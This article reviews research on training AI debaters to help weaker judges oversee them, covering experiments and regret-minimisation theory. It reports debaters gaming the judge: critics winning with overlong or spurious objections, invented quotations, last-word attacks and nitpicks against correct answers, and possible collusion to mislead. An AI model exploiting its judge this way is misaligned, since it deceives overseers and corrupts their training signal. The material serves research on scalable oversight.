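Training with Bob prevented this. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% on new problems compared with 72.6% without Bob. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than raising it, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

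#### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early experiments without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, which impressed the judge whether or not they were right. The researchers then penalised critiques over a set length, testing limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. All three limits kept the game balanced, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

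A word limit can also stop Bob from fully explaining a subtle mistake. In 100 words, he can say that Alice divided by zero in the fourth line, but he may not be able to show why a plausible lemma fails. The restriction that made training work therefore also discourages long arguments.

#### Did the debaters reach an equilibrium?

The researchers tested this partly by having versions of Alice play slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After about 40% of training, neither side was clearly improving, and they saw no clear sign that the debaters were cycling through the same strategies.

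That is consistent with an equilibrium but doesn't prove they reached one. Each version met only opponents from nearby stages of training, and a very different opponent might have beaten it. A stricter test would be to freeze Alice, train a new Bob only to beat her, and measure how far her win rate falls, then repeat this with the roles reversed.

Even a stable game may not be an honest one. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely later. He learned to point out steps that Alice really had skipped, but also to complain about trivial ambiguities in the problem. He did this even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because he earned more reward when the judge rejected them. Rewards also overrode bad instructions for Alice, who reached a similar peak accuracy even when the researchers told her to give wrong answers. They called this a mild test, because an instruction is easier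 to overcome than a dishonest habit a model has already learned.

#### What happened with an even weaker judge

To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique now helped, although it had made no difference with the ordinary judge. With this extra turn, training with the weakened judge led to almost the same accuracy as training with the ordinary judge without it.

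The debates themselves were less encouraging, because the debaters hadn't learned the careful exchange that the theory describes. Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and she responded with bold type, capital letters and accusations of her own. The judge did pay more attention to the mathematics when it saw her reply.

The judge also limited how well Bob learned to argue for the truth. In a separate experiment, he learned to classify Alice's solutions accurately when the researchers rewarded him for correct classifications, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. He could tell which solutions were correct, but the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently to give him a clear training signal.

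### Learning to attack when nobody can reply

Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar experiment in 2026, but were less successful at protecting the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that the proposer's accuracy on their mathematics problems rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The DeepMind researchers attribute part of the difference to the task, which the model could do almost perfectly before training. They think this was why Wells and colleagues had to restrict how long the model could reason.

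In preliminary runs of this kind of debate, a critic with two turns learned to exploit the order of speaking. It agreed with the proposer in its first turn and condemned the answer in its second, when the proposer could no longer respond. The critic learned this from a reward for winning, without explicit backward induction. In these runs, the judge increasingly rejected correct answers.

The proposer nevertheless kept improving, which can happen even with a poor judge. If the judge accepts only 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, correct answers are still rewarded four times as often, so training makes them more common. The improvement stops only when the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts correct answers no more often than wrong ones. Before that point, debate can train the proposer well even if the judge's verdicts are too unreliable to use directly.

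Developers could have both sides make their final statements simultaneously, so that the critic no longer gets the last word. That would stop this trick, but exaggerated objections could still work. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes preventing debaters from exploiting the judge as an open problem and says a jury of diverse judges might help.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

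In the DeepMind experiments, a fixed critic from an outside model did no better than having no critic, so the researchers concluded that Bob has to train alongside Alice. *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, by Gould and colleagues (2026), reports a contrasting result, using sampling as a substitute for training because it takes less compute. According to the DeepMind researchers' summary, adding critiques improved accuracy, but optimising the critic through self-play added little.

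The method is a small version of backward induction. A model writes several answers and several critiques of each. The procedure then picks the answer that holds up best against its most damaging critique, on the assumption that the critic will use that one. With eight options per turn, a two-turn debate has 64 possible endings for the judge to evaluate, and a ten-turn debate would have more than a billion.

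Sampling can find only statements the model already makes reasonably often. In training, a critic can gradually develop a strategy it would almost never have tried at first, including a new way to fool the judge. Gould and colleagues therefore treat success with sampling as necessary but not sufficient for debate training to work. The two results may also differ because the critics and tasks were different, so they don't settle how much the critic needs to learn.

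Elasky and colleagues didn't train any debaters, but they measured whether debate would give better rewards for training. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with little change in how often they rejected right ones. This improvement would be useful in training if it lasted, but the debaters hadn't learned to exploit the judge. In an online discussion, Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that their format wasn't adversarial and said they wanted to test debate under the pressure of training. They also left open whether rebuttals, which added nothing in their experiments, would matter during training.

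### An attempt to train a prover and an estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models for prover-estimator debate, in which the prover divides a claim into parts and the estimator estimates how likely each part is to be true. They used questions from QuALITY and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models judged by checking the final claims.

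Training had little effect. The estimator's accuracy with the smallest model stayed around 60%, and its probabilities didn't reliably improve. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave all of them a probability of about 50%, although it could read the story.

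The prover may have learned almost nothing. That would explain the measurements more simply than the paper's abstract, which says the agents converge to "degenerate strategies" and exploit the estimator's weaknesses. The smallest model trained for at most 100 iterations, and the prover updated once every five, so it had at most 20 updates.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn by gradual adjustment. Bad subclaims make the judge's answers noisy, noisy answers make it harder for the estimator to learn, and a poor estimator gives the prover a confusing reward. This could plausibly make training fail at any scale. But they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes, which makes it hard to accept their claim that the failure was not a matter of scale or implementation.

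Guan and Hou's training method also departed from the theory. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator to match the judge's answers about subclaims, so the two models weren't playing the zero-sum game in the theorem. They also didn't test for obfuscated arguments, because training failed first.

They propose building up to the full game in stages. Developers would first make sure the judge's answers are consistent, then collect coherent subclaims, train the estimator on those, and only afterwards let both models learn together. Obfuscated arguments would come last. This plan seems sensible, and it resembles starting Bob on the last choice in the million-number debate.

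### What regret minimisation guarantees

A mathematical theory explains how players can approach an equilibrium by playing repeatedly. It uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by using the best single strategy in every game. Suppose the honest debater in the warehouse example wins 50 of 100 debates but would have won 60 with the best single strategy, which is always presenting the witness. The debater's regret is 10 wins, or 0.1 per debate.

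If both players' regret per game shrinks towards zero in a zero-sum game, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium. The debaters in the warehouse example may keep switching between options, but over many debates each option comes up about half the time.

Reaching the equilibrium is difficult because debaters have so many possible strategies. In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) put the number at perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰, since a debater can say almost anything. The usual algorithms keep track of every strategy, so they could never finish even one step.

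*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the debater has an oracle, which stands in for a capable AI model. In a single step, the oracle searches all possible strategies and returns the one that would have done best against the opponent's moves so far.

Surprisingly, that isn't enough. The unavoidable regret can still grow with the square root of the number of strategies, which here would be 2⁵⁰⁰. A debater who always chooses the best response to the past is predictable, and an opponent can take advantage of that. The solution is a smooth oracle, which adds a random bonus to each strategy before choosing the best. After T debates with N possible strategies, the total regret is then at most on the order of

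√(T ln N)

The natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 693, so after a million debates the regret per debate would be about 0.026, leaving out constant factors. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that controls a stricter form of regret, which matters when a game isn't zero-sum. Ordinary debate is zero-sum, so it needs only the simpler form.

#### Who does the searching?

The guarantee requires the oracle to find the best of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. This brings back the 2018 theorem's assumption that debaters can search the whole debate tree. A trained language model finds good replies, but nobody can guarantee that it finds the best ones. Hazan described the algorithm as "not yet practical".

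The guarantee also applies to the debaters' average play over all of training, but developers usually keep only the final model. If the debaters' strategies are still cycling when training ends, the final model may play very differently from that average.

The bound is weaker for longer debates because a strategy has to include a reply to everything the opponent might say at every stage. If each debater chooses between two statements per turn, the second speaker needs a plan for two situations in a one-exchange debate and 2,046 in a ten-exchange debate. The bound then requires about a thousand times as many debates to guarantee the same regret. That is a worst case, and a debater who discovers a simple rule, such as disputing the false half, could learn much faster.

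Chen and colleagues also tried the idea with GPT-3.5 on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions, without training any models. They added noise to the judge's feedback and made the debaters' statements more random. With both changes, the judge chose the right answer more often than in the control group (p = 0.045). They tested three variants against the control and used a one-sided test, so this is weak evidence that randomness helps.

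### Learning what convinces the judge

Regret minimisation treats the judge's verdicts as a fixed table of rewards. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who don't yet know which arguments the judge will accept. The debaters debate a series of questions and see only the verdicts, not the right answers. The first debater makes a mistake whenever it proposes a wrong answer, even if that answer wins.

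In one example, every debate is about the same yes-or-no question, and the first debater has two possible arguments. With one, the judge gives the right answer whatever the opponent replies, while with the other, the judge gives whichever answer the opponent's reply supports. The first debater doesn't know which is which, so it starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only when it loses.

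A good opponent always argues for the other answer, so the first debater loses until it finds the right answer and the decisive argument. It makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average along the way. If the opponent instead always supports whatever the first debater said, the first debater never loses and so never changes. In one case out of four, it starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, and is then wrong every time.

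An opponent that replies badly can still be optimal by one standard. If the first debater plays perfectly, every reply loses, so an opponent that cares only about its worst possible result has no reason to prefer a good reply. Lechner and colleagues propose measuring the opponent by its regret instead, which doesn't count debates that it couldn't have won. They prove that the first debater makes no more mistakes than the two debaters' combined regret. In practice, reinforcement learning rewards actual wins rather than worst cases, so an opponent would learn that real objections win more debates, but only if it sometimes tried them.

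#### Would cooperation work better?

Lechner and colleagues also construct a case in which opposed debaters can be wrong on half the questions even if they minimise regret, whereas cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. When debaters cooperate, the second debater raises objections in good faith, to help both learn how the judge decides.

They suggest that developers should explore cooperative training. I doubt this would help with dishonest systems. Their cooperating debaters aim to give right answers, which is the behaviour that debate is supposed to produce. Developers who see only the verdicts can't directly reward right answers, and two debaters who share a reward for favourable verdicts could learn to mislead the judge together.

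#### How much damage do wrong verdicts do?

The paper's result about an unreliable judge is more worrying. Let d be the most mistakes that the best cooperating debaters can be forced to make when the judge always follows its own rule correctly. If the judge gives k corrupted verdicts, in some cases the number of mistakes grows in proportion to k times d. With d at 10 and 100 corrupted verdicts, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. By comparison, suppose a learner sees the answers directly and can be forced to make at most 10 mistakes when none are corrupted. With 100 corrupted answers, it would make at most about 140 mistakes, ignoring constant factors.

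Debaters are more vulnerable because they learn from a verdict only whether an argument worked. In another example, the judge's rule gives the right verdict in three of the four possible debates on each question. Cooperating debaters can learn the right answer with fewer than nine mistakes on average, no matter how many questions they face. But if a third of the verdicts are corrupted at random, right and wrong verdicts become equally common, and the debaters can only guess.

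These are worst cases, and real judges' verdicts may be easier to learn from. But the result adds a reason to worry about the judge's mistakes. Earlier sections showed how a debater can steer towards mistakes it knows about, and here mistakes do lasting damage even when both debaters are trying to find the truth.

### What a test of long arguments would need

None of the trained debaters had to follow an argument down many levels. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters made two statements each, the DeepMind debates had two or three turns in total, and Guan and Hou kept their debates shallow to save computing power. These experiments can't show whether debaters would learn a refutation that takes 20 rounds, or whether a judge would reward it.

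The million-number debate could be used to test whether training reaches the equilibrium. Developers would train debaters on lists of four numbers, then eight, then sixteen, with a judge that could add only one pair, and then test them on longer lists. Bob would keep winning if he had learned to dispute the false half and could calculate the sums, but he would fail if he had only memorised how short debates go. Developers could repeat the test with debates that Alice may abandon early, to see whether Bob still learns to object when the judge has an inference depth of only one or two.

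That would test the structure of long arguments in a setting where the correct next move is easy to define. For a disputed research plan, debaters would also have to learn which part of the argument to question. People can't judge the hundreds of thousands of debates that training may require, so developers would have to train against a model of human judgement and check that the debaters hadn't merely learned to score well with the model.
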